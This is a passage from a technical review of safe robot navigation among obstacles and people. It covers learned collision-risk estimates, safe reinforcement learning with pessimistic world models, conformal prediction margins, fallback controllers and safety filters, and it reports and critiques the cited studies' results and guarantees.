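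The method describes each situation by four numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the average open distance ahead, the length of the straight free path and the car's speed. It then looks up training cases with similar numbers. Let kᵢ be the similarity of case i, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if that case led to a collision and 0 otherwise. The estimated collision probability is

$$P=\frac{a+\sum_i k_i\,y_i}{a+b+\sum_i k_i} .$$

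The numbers a and b act as counts of imaginary collisions and imaginary safe outcomes, and they add up to 5. The value of a is zero if the car can stop within the visible free space and positive otherwise.

Suppose a is 3 for a fast turn around a blind corner. In a familiar hallway with the equivalent of 100 similar cases, two of them collisions, the estimate is 5/105, or 4.8%. In a forest with the equivalent of 0.1 similar cases and no collisions, it is 3/5.1, or 59%. The car therefore takes the turn in the hallway and brakes in the forest.

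In random simulated hallways, the car trained on similar hallways drove about 80% faster than the conventional planner without crashing. On average, it exceeded the stopping-distance limit by 5.75 m, which shows how cautious that limit was in these hallways. Richter and colleagues then tested the same car on 25 maps that combined hallways with forest. It succeeded in all of them with the prior and in 12% without it. Without the prior or relevant data, every action got the same estimate of 50%, so the car chose the fastest one.

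The real car crossed a cluttered laboratory in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 for the conventional planner. In the large open areas of a university building, the number of similar cases fell to almost zero and the prior took over, as intended.

If a new place is dangerous for a reason that the four numbers do not capture, the method will still find many similar cases and rely on them. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that designing such descriptions by hand is difficult. Their obstacles were also stationary, whereas a robot among people would need a description that distinguishes a pedestrian who is about to turn from one who is not.

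### An upper bound on a fast approximation

Herrmann, Zach and colleagues, in *Safe and Efficient Path Planning under Uncertainty via Deep Collision Probability Fields*, use an ensemble for a narrower task. Their networks approximate the collision probability for two rectangular objects, such as cars, when the uncertainty about the obstacle's position, angle and size is already known. Calculating this by simulation takes too long during planning, so they ran the simulations in advance, with up to four million random draws per case, and trained the networks on the results. The dataset has a billion cases and took 80 hours to generate.

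The networks' structure pushes the risk estimate towards 1 when the robot is very close to the obstacle and towards 0 when it is far away. This keeps the estimates sensible where training cases are scarce. The planner uses ten networks and compares the upper end of a 95% confidence interval with the risk limit.

That upper end is less pessimistic than it may seem. A standard confidence interval for the mean of ten estimates extends only about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, whereas Kahn and colleagues add as many as two in their robot tests. The interval also narrows as the designer adds networks, even if all the networks make the same mistake.

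The average of the ten networks was within the simulation's own margin of error in 82% of test cases. Checking 1,024 positions at once on a graphics processor, the networks took 0.011 milliseconds per position. A sampling method that stops as soon as the answer is clear took 9.4 milliseconds per position for a risk limit of 0.1%. The networks' speed advantage depends on checking many positions together. One at a time, they took 2.6 milliseconds per position, which is slower than sampling for a risk limit of 10%.

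In 100 planning problems with stationary obstacles, the planner with the networks failed to find a path in 23, compared with 30 for the faster of two sampling methods. On the problems that all the methods solved, it took 335 seconds on average, and that sampling method took 1,224. Both are far too slow for a robot moving among people, although a simpler planner worked in real time in a small demonstration where one robot overtook another.

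In a simulated overtaking test, the car overtook less often under stricter risk limits. With a limit of 10%, it overtook in all 50 trials. With 1% it stayed behind in three trials, and with 0.1% in five. The car never exceeded the limit, which applies to each time step and not to the whole manoeuvre.

The confidence interval covers only the networks' approximation error. If the forecast wrongly places a pedestrian two metres from the robot's path, all ten networks can produce similar risk estimates that are accurate for the forecast position but wrong for the pedestrian's actual position.

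### Agreement does not prove accuracy

An ensemble cannot detect errors that all its networks share. If the recordings contain only adults, five networks may all treat a running child as a distant adult and estimate the risk at 2%. The spread is then close to zero, so no reasonable k will raise the estimate much.

*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty is a poor signal of risk. In its simulations, a robot crossed a 10 by 10 m area with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. All the models learned from the same 200 runs and were tested with the same planner. The robot collided in 38% of runs when it planned with an ensemble of three networks and in 12% with a single recurrent network.

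The recurrent network also made more accurate predictions, so this difference does not show that the ensemble was the problem. But the ensemble also led to worse plans than another, less accurate single network. Accuracy averaged over all situations is a poor measure of accuracy near obstacles, where the planner needs it most.

A designer can test a pessimistic estimate on recordings that the networks have not seen. Among cases with an estimated collision risk of about 5%, no more than about 5% should end in a collision. The test is informative only if the recordings include the unfamiliar situations that the extra caution is supposed to cover.

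### Pessimism in learned world models

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, by trying actions and receiving rewards. Trial and error is dangerous for a real robot, so some methods first learn a world model, which predicts how the robot and its surroundings will change after each action. They then train the policy on experience simulated with this model. However, the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes and be safe only in the simulation.

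As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, address this with a method called LAMBDA. It considers many world models θ that are consistent with the data. For a policy π, let J be the expected total reward, J_c the expected total safety cost and d the budget for that cost. LAMBDA solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ J(\pi,\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{\theta}\ J_c(\pi,\theta)\ \le\ d .$$

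The reward comes from the most favourable model and the safety cost from the least favourable one. The optimistic reward encourages the policy to try promising actions with uncertain outcomes, while the pessimistic cost rules out those that could be dangerous.

In practice, LAMBDA samples a few models and uses the highest value of each quantity. Suppose the cost budget is 25 and five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 21 and 34 for a shortcut. The average is 20, which is within the budget, but LAMBDA rejects the shortcut because the highest prediction, 34, exceeds it.

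The highest of five sampled costs is still a weak upper bound on the true cost. If the true cost is equally likely to take any rank among the six values, it exceeds all five samples one time in six. Training can increase this probability because it favours policies whose costs the sampled models underestimate.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six simulated tasks in which a robot saw only camera images and had to avoid hazards. Of the methods they compared, only LAMBDA kept safety violations within the allowed limit in all six tasks by the end of training, though it failed to learn to push a box to a goal, which was one of the tasks. When they replaced the highest sampled values with averages, the policies were less safe and earned less reward.

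The budget allowed an average cost of 25 in a run of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, a robot could be unsafe for 25 steps in every run and still meet the budget. LAMBDA met the budget only at the end of training. As and colleagues leave safety during training as an open problem.

### Tuning the pessimism from real costs

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to limit violations during training too. Their method, CAP, adds a penalty to each predicted safety cost c:

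$$c_{\text{high}}=c+w\,u .$$

Here u measures the model's uncertainty about the current situation and action. After each real run, the method compares the measured cost J_c with the budget d and updates the weight:

$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+\alpha\,(J_c-d) .$$

With α = 0.01, a run that exceeds the budget by 10 raises w by 0.1. This update rule resembles those for adaptive margins, but it uses the total cost of a run instead of a single forecast error.

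Ma and colleagues prove that, for small problems with a finite number of situations and actions, a large enough penalty keeps every policy within budget during training, with a chosen probability. The required penalty is very large. On a grid of 64 cells with four actions, at 95% confidence for a single round of training, their bound on the model's error is √(79.4/n), where n is how many times the robot has tried a given action in a given cell. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless below about 80 tries. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 8,000 tries of every action in every cell. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may leave no acceptable policy, so they adjust the weight instead.

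With the adjustable weight, CAP had no violations in 100 random grid worlds. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, it broke the limit in fewer than two of its 100 training runs. Two standard methods for safe reinforcement learning needed ten times as much experience to earn a similar reward, and broke the limit in 108 and 203 of their 1,000 runs. Fixed weights did worse than the adjustable one. Low weights led to more violations, and a very high weight prevented learning.

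The results were less impressive in a racing game where the car was never supposed to skid. CAP's car skidded in about 93 of 200 training runs, only slightly fewer than the 101 for the best competing method. The proof does not cover tasks like this, where neural networks replace the table of situations.

In the running task, u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble outputs. Kahn and colleagues warn that this kind of output can stay small in unfamiliar situations. Ma and colleagues can compensate by raising w, but only after a real run has been too costly.

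Newer methods are designed to intervene before the robot exceeds its budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents one that starts with a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 15, the robot may continue if the estimate is 8, but switches to the safe policy at once if it is 12. The estimate includes an uncertainty penalty, as in CAP, and becomes less pessimistic as the robot collects data.

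*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four networks to predict future safety costs and uses the highest prediction to decide which actions to block. The paper calls this a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely, not a guaranteed upper bound.

### A crowd policy with a limit on intrusions

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with adaptive prediction regions. The policy receives each person's forecast positions and an adaptive margin for each forecast step, so it can learn to keep away from people whose motion is hard to predict. A trained policy needs only milliseconds to choose an action.

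The policy must also limit its intrusions. An intrusion occurs when the robot is within 0.25 m of a person's body, or inside the region around that person's forecast position for either of the next two steps. The cost at each time step is the depth of the deepest intrusion in metres, multiplied by 2.5. The policy is trained to keep the average total cost per run at a chosen limit. A limit of 0.4 corresponds to 0.16 m of intrusion, summed over the run. Yao and colleagues limit intrusions instead of collisions because collisions are too rare to give the policy regular feedback.

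Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so the policy tends to end up with an average cost close to the limit.

In the simulations, the robot crossed a 12 by 12 m area with 20 people who ignored it. The table shows collision rates for the crowd used in training and three unfamiliar ones. In the first unfamiliar crowd, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s. In the second, people followed a different model of walking, and in the third they moved in tight groups.

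| Policy | Training crowd | Fast walkers | Different model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| Forecasts and margins | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Forecasts, margins and a limit on intrusions | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

Supplying the margins and limiting the intrusions each reduced collisions in all four crowds. The limit made the larger difference in the training crowd and among fast walkers, and the two changes helped about equally in the other crowds. Yao and colleagues did not test a limit with fixed margins, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the margins being adaptive. A simple predictor that assumes people keep their current velocity gave nearly the same completion rates as a neural network, including 87% for both among fast walkers.

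In the training crowd, the complete method lengthened the average trip from 12.9 to 17.5 seconds. Designers can adjust the balance between trip time and collisions by changing the limit. When Yao and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.8, trip time fell from 18.5 to 13.6 seconds, but the collision rate rose from 2.8% to 5.4%.

The assumption that people ignore the robot is itself pessimistic, and policies trained under it collided less when people's behavior changed. They collided in 0.1% of runs when people made way for the robot, while policies trained among people who made way collided in almost half their runs when people stopped doing so.

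Yao and colleagues also ran the policy, without further training, on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace. The robot slowed down and passed behind a person who crossed its path. They do not report collision or completion rates for these trials. The trials mainly show that the system can run with a laser scanner that measures only six times a second.

### Ellipses and a limit on the worst runs

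Forecast errors are often larger in one direction than in others. For example, a predictor may accurately forecast which way someone is walking but not how fast. A circular region has to be large enough to cover errors in the worst direction, so it also blocks space where the person is unlikely to be. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circles with ellipses.

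For each person and forecast step, the method keeps a running record of the size and direction of past errors. It summarizes them in a matrix S, which sets the shape and orientation of the ellipse but not its area. An adaptive rule like the one used by Yao and colleagues sets the size τ. An error e, written as a vector, falls inside the ellipse if

$$\sqrt{e^{\top}S^{-1}e}\ \le\ \tau .$$

Suppose the errors make the ellipse four times as long as it is wide, and τ is 0.4 m. The ellipse then extends 0.8 m from the forecast position along the walking direction and 0.2 m to either side. A circle that reaches as far forward has four times the area. This circle would stop the robot in the two-person scene, where the gap is 2.5 m wide and the largest circular margin that fits is 0.65 m. With the ellipse, the robot could pass if the long axis were parallel to its path, but not if the axis pointed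 across the gap.

The other change is that Li and colleagues apply the safety cost limit to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 5% of recent training runs. Suppose the worst five of 100 runs had costs of 20, 15, 12, 9 and 9, and the other 95 had costs of 1 each. The average over all the runs is 1.6, well below the budget of 8, but the average of the worst five is 13, so λ rises.

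The method uses CVaR only to set λ, the weight the policy must give to safety. The policy update uses average costs, so it does not concentrate on the worst runs. The method also caps λ at 2, so a tail cost above the budget cannot raise it past that value.

Li and colleagues compared their method with Yao and colleagues' method in the training crowd and three new crowds. In the new crowds, streams of people crossed the robot's route, streams merged along it, or three quarters of the people sped up during the run. The table shows collision rates over 1,250 runs per setting.

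| Crowd | Yao and colleagues | Tail limit with circles | Tail limit with ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crowd | 2.7% | Not reported | 2.2% |
| Crossing streams | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Merging streams | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| People speed up | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The ellipses helped most in the crossing streams. When people sped up, the version with circles already achieved almost all the improvement. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement with circles to training with the tail limit, but they also changed how the method calculates the safety cost, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

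The new policy made slightly faster trips than the one by Yao and colleagues in all four crowds, but it spent more of its time in places that people were about to occupy. In the training crowd, this share was 4.3%, compared with 3.1% for the policy by Yao and colleagues.

Coverage fell short of the 90% target in the unfamiliar crowds. In the crossing streams, the regions for the next step contained the true position 76.7% of the time with circles and 81.4% with ellipses. At the 40th time step, coverage was 52% with circles and 74% with ellipses. The method caps the size of the regions to leave the robot room to move, so even the long-run coverage guarantee of adaptive conformal inference does not apply.

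### What an average limit means for a single run

LAMBDA, CAP and the method of Yao and colleagues limit average cost. A policy can meet a limit of 0.4 even if 5% of its runs have a cost of 8, provided the other 95% have zero cost. Yao and colleagues therefore claim only "expected safety" for their method.

A tail limit reduces this problem but does not remove it. Li and colleagues cap the cost of any time step at 3, even for a collision, while the budget for the worst runs is 8. A run with a brief collision and few other close encounters can therefore stay within the budget. The reward separately penalizes collisions, but this sets no limit on how often they happen.

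Both crowd methods also enforce their limits only during training. After that, λ has no effect. The prediction regions keep adapting, but the policy's response to them is fixed. If people behave differently from those in the simulator, the cost can exceed the limit without triggering a correction. Enforcing a limit in every run requires checking individual actions while the robot is moving, for example with a filter that can override the policy.

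## What the robot does when no plan passes the safety test

A wide safety margin can leave a planner with no plan that satisfies its constraints. Roboticists call such a planning problem infeasible. The robot still needs a command within a fraction of a second, and braking may violate the constraints too. Many safety guarantees hold only if a feasible plan always exists.

### How a planner runs out of plans

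The planning problem can become infeasible when the constraint tightens after the robot has entered a gap. If the gap is blocked beforehand, the robot can wait in front of it. In the two-person scene, a margin of 0.6 m requires the robot to stay 1.2 m from each forecast position. The gap leaves it 1.25 m, so it can enter. Suppose one forecast misses while the robot is exactly between the two people, and the proportional rule described earlier widens the margin to 0.78 m, which raises the required distance to 1.38 m. At 1 m/s, with steps of 0.2 seconds, the robot can reach that distance only at the third step, so every plan breaks the constraint at the first two. Stopping is the worst choice, because the robot then stays too close for the whole plan.

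Vu and Nguyen describe another reason every plan can fail the test. Their planner limits how quickly the clearance may shrink from one planned step to the next. Conformal margins are larger for later forecast steps, so the clearance can shrink even if the planned path does not approach the obstacle. Each new forecast also shifts the prediction regions, and together these changes can rule out every plan.

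### Guarantees that assume a plan exists

The guarantees in Lindemann et al. and Dixit et al. and the replanning theorem in Rahaman et al. hold only if the planner finds a valid plan at every step. Dixit et al. leave fallback controllers to future work.

*HumanHalo* (2025), which presents a planner for small drones flying among people, states the condition as an assumption. A designer could enforce it by keeping the drone within a set of states from which a verified fallback controller can always keep it safe. But the computation needed to find that set grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten grid points per variable, four variables need 10,000 points and eight need 100 million. *HumanHalo* instead checks the assumption in tests, where the planner found a valid plan throughout every nominal run.

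Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, remove the assumption for trips of a fixed length. In ordinary replanning, each new prediction region replaces the old one, and it may cover a place that the old region left free. Their planner keeps all the regions calculated so far. For a future step τ, the robot has to be clear of only one of them:

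$$\max_{0\le s\le t}\Big\{\|p_\tau-\hat y_{\tau|s}\|-r-C_{\tau|s}\Big\}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here ŷ(τ|s) is the forecast for step τ made at time s, and C(τ|s) is its margin. A position that satisfies this condition now will also satisfy it later, because new regions only add ways to meet it. The unused part of the old plan therefore remains valid.

Avoiding one region is enough only if every region contains the person, so the calibration must cover every pair of forecast time and target time, or 210 pairs for a trip of 20 steps. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, Stamouli and colleagues give each calibration trajectory a single score, here its largest scaled error over all the pairs.

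The test used three simulated pedestrians and a risk level of 10%. The regions held for 973 of 1,000 test trajectories. In one example run, the robot had to reach its goal by the 20th step. With the method of Lindemann and colleagues, the goal was free at the start but fell inside a pedestrian's unsafe area 0.25 seconds later, which left no valid plan. The goal remained free with the new method.

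The method needs a valid plan for the whole trip at the start, which the simulated car of Lindemann and colleagues did not have at its crowded intersection. It also has a weakness when a pedestrian turns sharply, because the old and new unsafe areas may no longer overlap. Every position is then clear of at least one of them, so the constraint no longer restricts the robot. This can happen only if the person has left one of the areas, so such trips fall within the 10% that the guarantee allows to fail.

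### Penalties instead of hard limits

A hard constraint rules out any plan that breaks it. A soft constraint allows violations at a price:

$$\min\ \text{cost}+w\sum_{k,j}\sigma_{k,j}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|p_k-\hat y_{k,j}\|\ \ge\ r+m-\sigma_{k,j},\quad \sigma_{k,j}\ge 0 .$$

The slack σ is the size of the clearance violation in metres, and w is the penalty per metre. Because σ can be as large as necessary, the clearance constraint can no longer make the problem infeasible.

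However, a planner with soft constraints may break the margin even when it has a valid alternative. In the two-person scene, going through the gap breaks the 0.91 m margin by 0.26 m. Suppose the penalty is w times the largest violation, and the detour scores 5 units worse than the direct path before the penalty. The planner then goes through the gap if w is below about 19 per metre and takes the detour if w is higher.

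Vu and Nguyen use a large weight to strongly favor keeping the margin whenever possible. If the software still fails to find a solution, the robot keeps its previous plan, which satisfied the constraints only for the forecasts available when the planner made it.

*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three fallbacks for a car whose planner runs out of time. The car can use the latest safe intermediate solution from the current cycle, continue with a safe part of the previous plan, or follow a separately computed trajectory that stops it inside the permitted driving area.

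### Filters that test a way out

A safety filter checks each command before the robot executes it. If the robot would still be able to reach safety afterwards, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes another command. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a fallback manoeuvre, which must keep the robot clear of obstacles and bring it to a state where it can remain safe.

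Model predictive shielding simulates one short interval of the preferred policy, followed by the fallback. If that combination is unsafe, the robot starts the fallback immediately. A filter called gatekeeper tests many switching times and looks for the longest safe one:

$$T^\star=\max\{\,T\le T_H:\ \text{preferred policy for } T \text{ seconds, then fallback, is safe}\,\}.$$

The robot continues with the preferred policy as long as T* is above zero. The third filter, a backup control barrier function, changes the command as little as possible while keeping the fallback available.

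Testing the fallback can make a filter overcautious, because the preferred policy may be safe when the fallback is not. Kim and colleagues show this in a simulated hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and the fallback was to hide in the pocket. With model predictive shielding or the barrier function, the robot kept retreating and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once until the obstacle passed, then reached the goal. Averaged over five trials, the preferred policy was in control 88% of the time with gatekeeper, 55% with model predictive shielding and 29% with the barrier function.

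The hallway check covered up to 22 seconds of motion. This is reasonable for an obstacle that moves so regularly, but pedestrian forecasts are far too uncertain over that period.

If no new plan passes the safety test, a robot using gatekeeper keeps following the last plan that passed, including the fallback at its end. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) states that this keeps the robot safe indefinitely if it has a valid plan at the start. Among people, the stored plan may be unsafe if the forecasts used to check it were wrong.

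### A filter trained in advance

In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) train a neural network to correct the commands of a learned navigation policy. The network receives the policy's planned path for the next seven steps (0.7 seconds), along with forecasts of other agents' motion and the conformal margins for those forecasts. It returns seven corrected commands, and the robot executes the first.

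The filter should keep the robot as close as possible to the policy's path while avoiding the prediction regions. Strawn and colleagues write avoidance as a hard constraint but turn it into a penalty for training. While the robot is moving, nothing checks whether a corrected command avoids the regions. Their guarantee assumes that the network meets the constraint, and they acknowledge that training achieves this only approximately.

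The filter was tested with two policies: GA3C-CADRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning to move among pedestrians, and ORCA, the crowd model mentioned earlier. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents.

| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C-CADRL | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C-CADRL with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
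| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter prevented about 80% of the learned policy's collisions and added 0.8 seconds to the average trip. It had little room to reduce ORCA's collisions, but it nearly halved the timeouts, which a filter that only added caution would be unlikely to do. Strawn and colleagues note that the trained network may behave differently from the policy it imitates. A version of the filter with Gaussian regions instead of conformal ones took 10.1 seconds on average.

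Ten collisions in 1,000 runs match the chosen risk level of 1%, but the calibration does not support a guarantee at that level. The method divides the risk among 80 steps, so a finite margin would need at least 7,999 calibration trajectories, but Strawn and colleagues collected 1,000. The test also does not show how the filter performs among people who ignore the robot, because the other agents followed a collision-avoidance policy.

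### When stopping is safe

The most common fallback is to brake. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) calls a robot passively safe if it can always come to a full stop before it touches anything. There are no collisions if everyone who moves follows this rule. If someone breaks it and collides with the robot, the robot is at least stationary, which keeps the impact small. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) applies the same principle in crowds by having the robot avoid inevitable collision states, from which a collision must follow within a certain time.

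Suppose a person walks straight towards the robot at speed v_p. The robot moves at speed v, reacts after a delay τ and brakes at a rate b. To stop before they touch, it needs a gap between the two bodies of at least

$$d\ =\ v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}+v_p\Big(\tau+\frac vb\Big).$$

When a robot moving at 1 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, the gap between it and a person walking toward it at 1.4 m/s shrinks by 1.2 m before the robot stops. If the robot starts at half that speed, the gap shrinks by 0.6 m. The person covers most of the distance in both cases, because they keep walking while the robot brakes.

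Once the robot has stopped, its safety depends on what others do. Most pedestrians will walk around a stationary robot, but someone looking at a phone may not, and a vehicle may be unable to stop or swerve in time. A useful fallback for a robot in a traffic lane must therefore move it out of the lane.

### CoCoNav: plan first, check afterwards

Guo and colleagues built CoCoNav to avoid infeasible planning problems without losing track of the risk. The planner works as follows:

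1. It updates a separate adaptive margin for each forecast step, using a proportional-integral rule.
2. It computes a plan with soft penalties for breaking those margins.
3. It checks the whole plan against the margins, as hard limits.
4. If the plan fails, it checks a small library of other manoeuvres, such as holding still, slowing down, and braking straight ahead or in a turn. It picks from those that pass, favouring wide clearance and smooth motion.
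5. If none passes, the robot brakes. The software records the step as uncertified unless the braking manoeuvre itself passes the check.

The main difference from many earlier filters is the last step, because CoCoNav does not assume that braking is safe.

The guarantee includes these failures. Let V be 1 at a step where the robot is closer to someone than the required distance, B be 1 where the tracker has missed a relevant person, and N be 1 where the chosen action is uncertified. Over T steps,

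$$\frac1T\sum V\ \le\ \delta+r_T+\frac1T\sum(B+N).$$

Suppose δ is 10%, the tracker misses someone at 2% of the steps and the action is uncertified at 5%. The robot may then be too close to someone at up to 17% of the steps, plus r_T. Unlike the theorems that assume a valid plan, this theorem still holds when planning fails, but each uncertified step raises the risk it allows. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the action was uncertified in their tests, so their results do not show how much risk the theorem allowed.

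The correction term r_T shrinks very slowly and depends on a constant in the update rule. After 2,000 steps, r_T is still about 21 percentage points if the constant is 1, and about 2 if it is 0.1. A smaller constant gives a better guarantee, but a run of misses makes the margin infinite sooner.

The margins also grow with the number of people the robot is tracking, because each margin must cover the combined error of all their forecasts. If eight forecasts are each wrong by 0.3 m, the combined error is 0.3 × √8, or 0.85 m, so the check applies a margin of at least 0.85 m to every person.

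### What the CoCoNav tests show

The main comparison used three patterns of crowd movement with 4, 8 and 12 simulated pedestrians, and ran each of the nine settings ten times. CoCoNav completed at least 80% of the runs in every setting and collided in at most 10%. Overall, it completed 83 of 90 runs and collided in two. With 12 pedestrians crossing its path, it completed 80% of its runs, while a sampling-based planner completed 10% and collided in every run.

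Guo and colleagues also tested the method with individual parts replaced, in a crowd of 8 people walking in random directions. In the first comparison, they changed only the rule for the margins.

| Margins | Completion rate | Collision rate | Time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s | 21.2 m |
| Proportional rule | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s | 15.2 m |
| Proportional-integral rule (CoCoNav) | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s | 13.9 m |

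The standard margins repeatedly became infinite, which left the planner without a valid plan. Both of the other rules solved this problem, and adding the integral term made little difference. The robot had a higher completion rate with CoCoNav's margins than with the standard ones, but it was no safer in this test. If each version had ten runs, as in the main comparison, the collision rates correspond to one collision with the standard margins and two with CoCoNav's, a difference that could easily be chance.

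In the second comparison, the margins stayed the same and the way of enforcing them changed.

| Planner | Average closest distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Very high penalties, no check | 0.65 m | 46.8 s |
| Soft penalties, no check | 0.52 m | 26.8 s |
| Soft penalties and check (CoCoNav) | 0.56 m | 28.8 s |

Very high penalties, which act almost like hard constraints, made the trips slow and erratic. The check added two seconds to the trip and 4 cm to the closest distance. With so few runs, the 4 cm gain could be due to chance, and Guo and colleagues give no collision rates for this comparison.

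CoCoNav also ran on a four-legged robot, replanning 50 times a second, but the paper reports no collision or completion rates for it. The paper notes as a further limitation that the margins cover only forecast errors, not errors in the robot's estimates of where it and the people are.

### The exposure window

Hu (2026), in *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, uses a simulated quadcopter with a learned navigation policy to study how the assumption about stopping affects a filter's caution. The filter checks each plan together with a fallback that ends in a safe state. The exposure window is the time until the robot reaches that state. Obstacles can hit the robot only during this window, so the filter does not have to predict their motion after that.

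The filter assumes that each obstacle roughly keeps its velocity and accelerates by at most a. The region it might occupy extends ½at² to either side of its straight path, plus an allowance for measurement errors. Hu's worst-case limit is 1 m/s², so the acceleration term adds 0.77 m on each side over a window of 1.24 seconds, and 2.4 m over the full 2.19 seconds that the filter simulates. Some of the test corridors are only 2 to 3 m wide.

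Hu shrinks these regions by adjusting the acceleration limit a while the robot flies. After each exposure window, the software calculates the smallest limit that would have covered the obstacle's motion. An adaptive rule then adjusts a, keeping it at or below 1 m/s². Slow and fast obstacles have separate limits because a nearly stationary obstacle may suddenly speed up. When Hu used a single limit for both in the crowd simulation, it was too low for 59% of the slow obstacles.

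The study also includes a learned fallback. A neural network proposes several manoeuvres, such as driving forward, moving sideways into a refuge or retreating, and each ends with braking. Unlike in the method of Strawn and colleagues, the filter applies the safety test to every proposal before the robot can use it, although a bad proposal may still waste time.

### Crowds that yield and traffic that does not

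Hu tested the filter under two assumptions. In yielding scenes, obstacles do not hit a robot that has stopped, so it can brake anywhere clear of walls. In non-yielding scenes, the robot is safe only in fixed zones outside the traffic, whose locations are given to the filter. The table shows completion rates and collisions for the yielding crowd and for four non-yielding scenes combined.

| Filter | Yielding crowd | Collisions | Non-yielding scenes | Collisions |
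|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 39 | 76.2% | 137 |
| Worst-case limit, simple fallback | 83.1% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Worst-case limit, learned fallback | 83.4% | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Calibrated limit, simple fallback | 95.0% | 0 | 38.5% | 0 |
| Calibrated limit, learned fallback | 95.6% | 0 | 75.7% | 0 |

In the yielding crowd, calibration restored all of the lost completion rate, and the choice of fallback hardly mattered because the robot stopped in about 1.2 seconds with any of them, too short a time for a sideways manoeuvre to make a difference. In traffic that did not yield, the robot needed both calibration, which shrank the regions enough to open a way through, and the learned fallback, which let it leave the lane sideways. When the filter checked the full 2.19 seconds instead of only the exposure window, completion fell from 75.7% to 48.4%.

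The averages hide large differences between scenes.

| Scene | No filter | Worst-case limit | Calibrated limit, learned fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding: Crowd | 95.5% | 83.1% | 95.6% |
| Yielding: Cross | 91.4% | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| Yielding: Open | 88.0% | 62.7% | 57.5% |
| Yielding: Pursuit | 82.5% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Yielding: Corridor | 32.0% | 18.1% | 20.4% |
| Non-yielding: Side Pocket | 26.4% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
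| Non-yielding: Crossing | 92.4% | 0% | 93.1% |
| Non-yielding: Stop-Go | 92.4% | 0% | 88.2% |
| Non-yielding: Motion Shift | 93.8% | 0% | 57.6% |

In Open, Pursuit, Corridor and Motion Shift, completion stayed far below that of the unfiltered policy. In Open, calibration did slightly worse than the worst-case limit. The crowd scene, where safety does not seem to reduce completion, is therefore the most favourable of the five yielding scenes.

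The percentages for the non-yielding scenes are consistent with 144 runs per scene, or 576 in total. If that count is right, all 137 of the unfiltered policy's failures were collisions, while the filtered robot left 140 runs unfinished without hitting anything. In Motion Shift, where obstacles change their motion partway through a run, the filter prevented 9 collisions but left 61 runs unfinished. A simpler shield that only reacts to nearby obstacles completed 97.2% of all runs, with 10 collisions.

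### How often the obstacles broke the limits

Although there were no collisions, the assumed regions were unreliable in the non-yielding scenes. At least one obstacle left its region during the exposure window in 17% of the plans. The target miss rate was 1% per obstacle, but the actual rate was 10%. Some obstacles accelerated at more than 1 m/s² when they reversed, which was the highest limit the calibration rule could set. The limit reached this maximum in about 19% of the plans, and each time it does, the long-run guarantee allows a higher miss rate. In the yielding scenes, fewer than 1% of the plans had a miss.

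Most of these misses had no effect because the robot replanned often. It followed each plan for an average of 1.7 steps before replacing it, while the exposure window was 89 steps long. An obstacle was outside its region at only 0.09% of the steps the robot executed. Hu therefore describes the lack of collisions as a statistical outcome, not an unconditional guarantee. If there were 576 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence.

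The filter also assumes that sensing errors stay within known limits and that the tracker never confuses one obstacle with another. All the tests were simulations, and Hu leaves flights with a physical quadcopter to future work.

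## Why cautious robots freeze, and what caution costs

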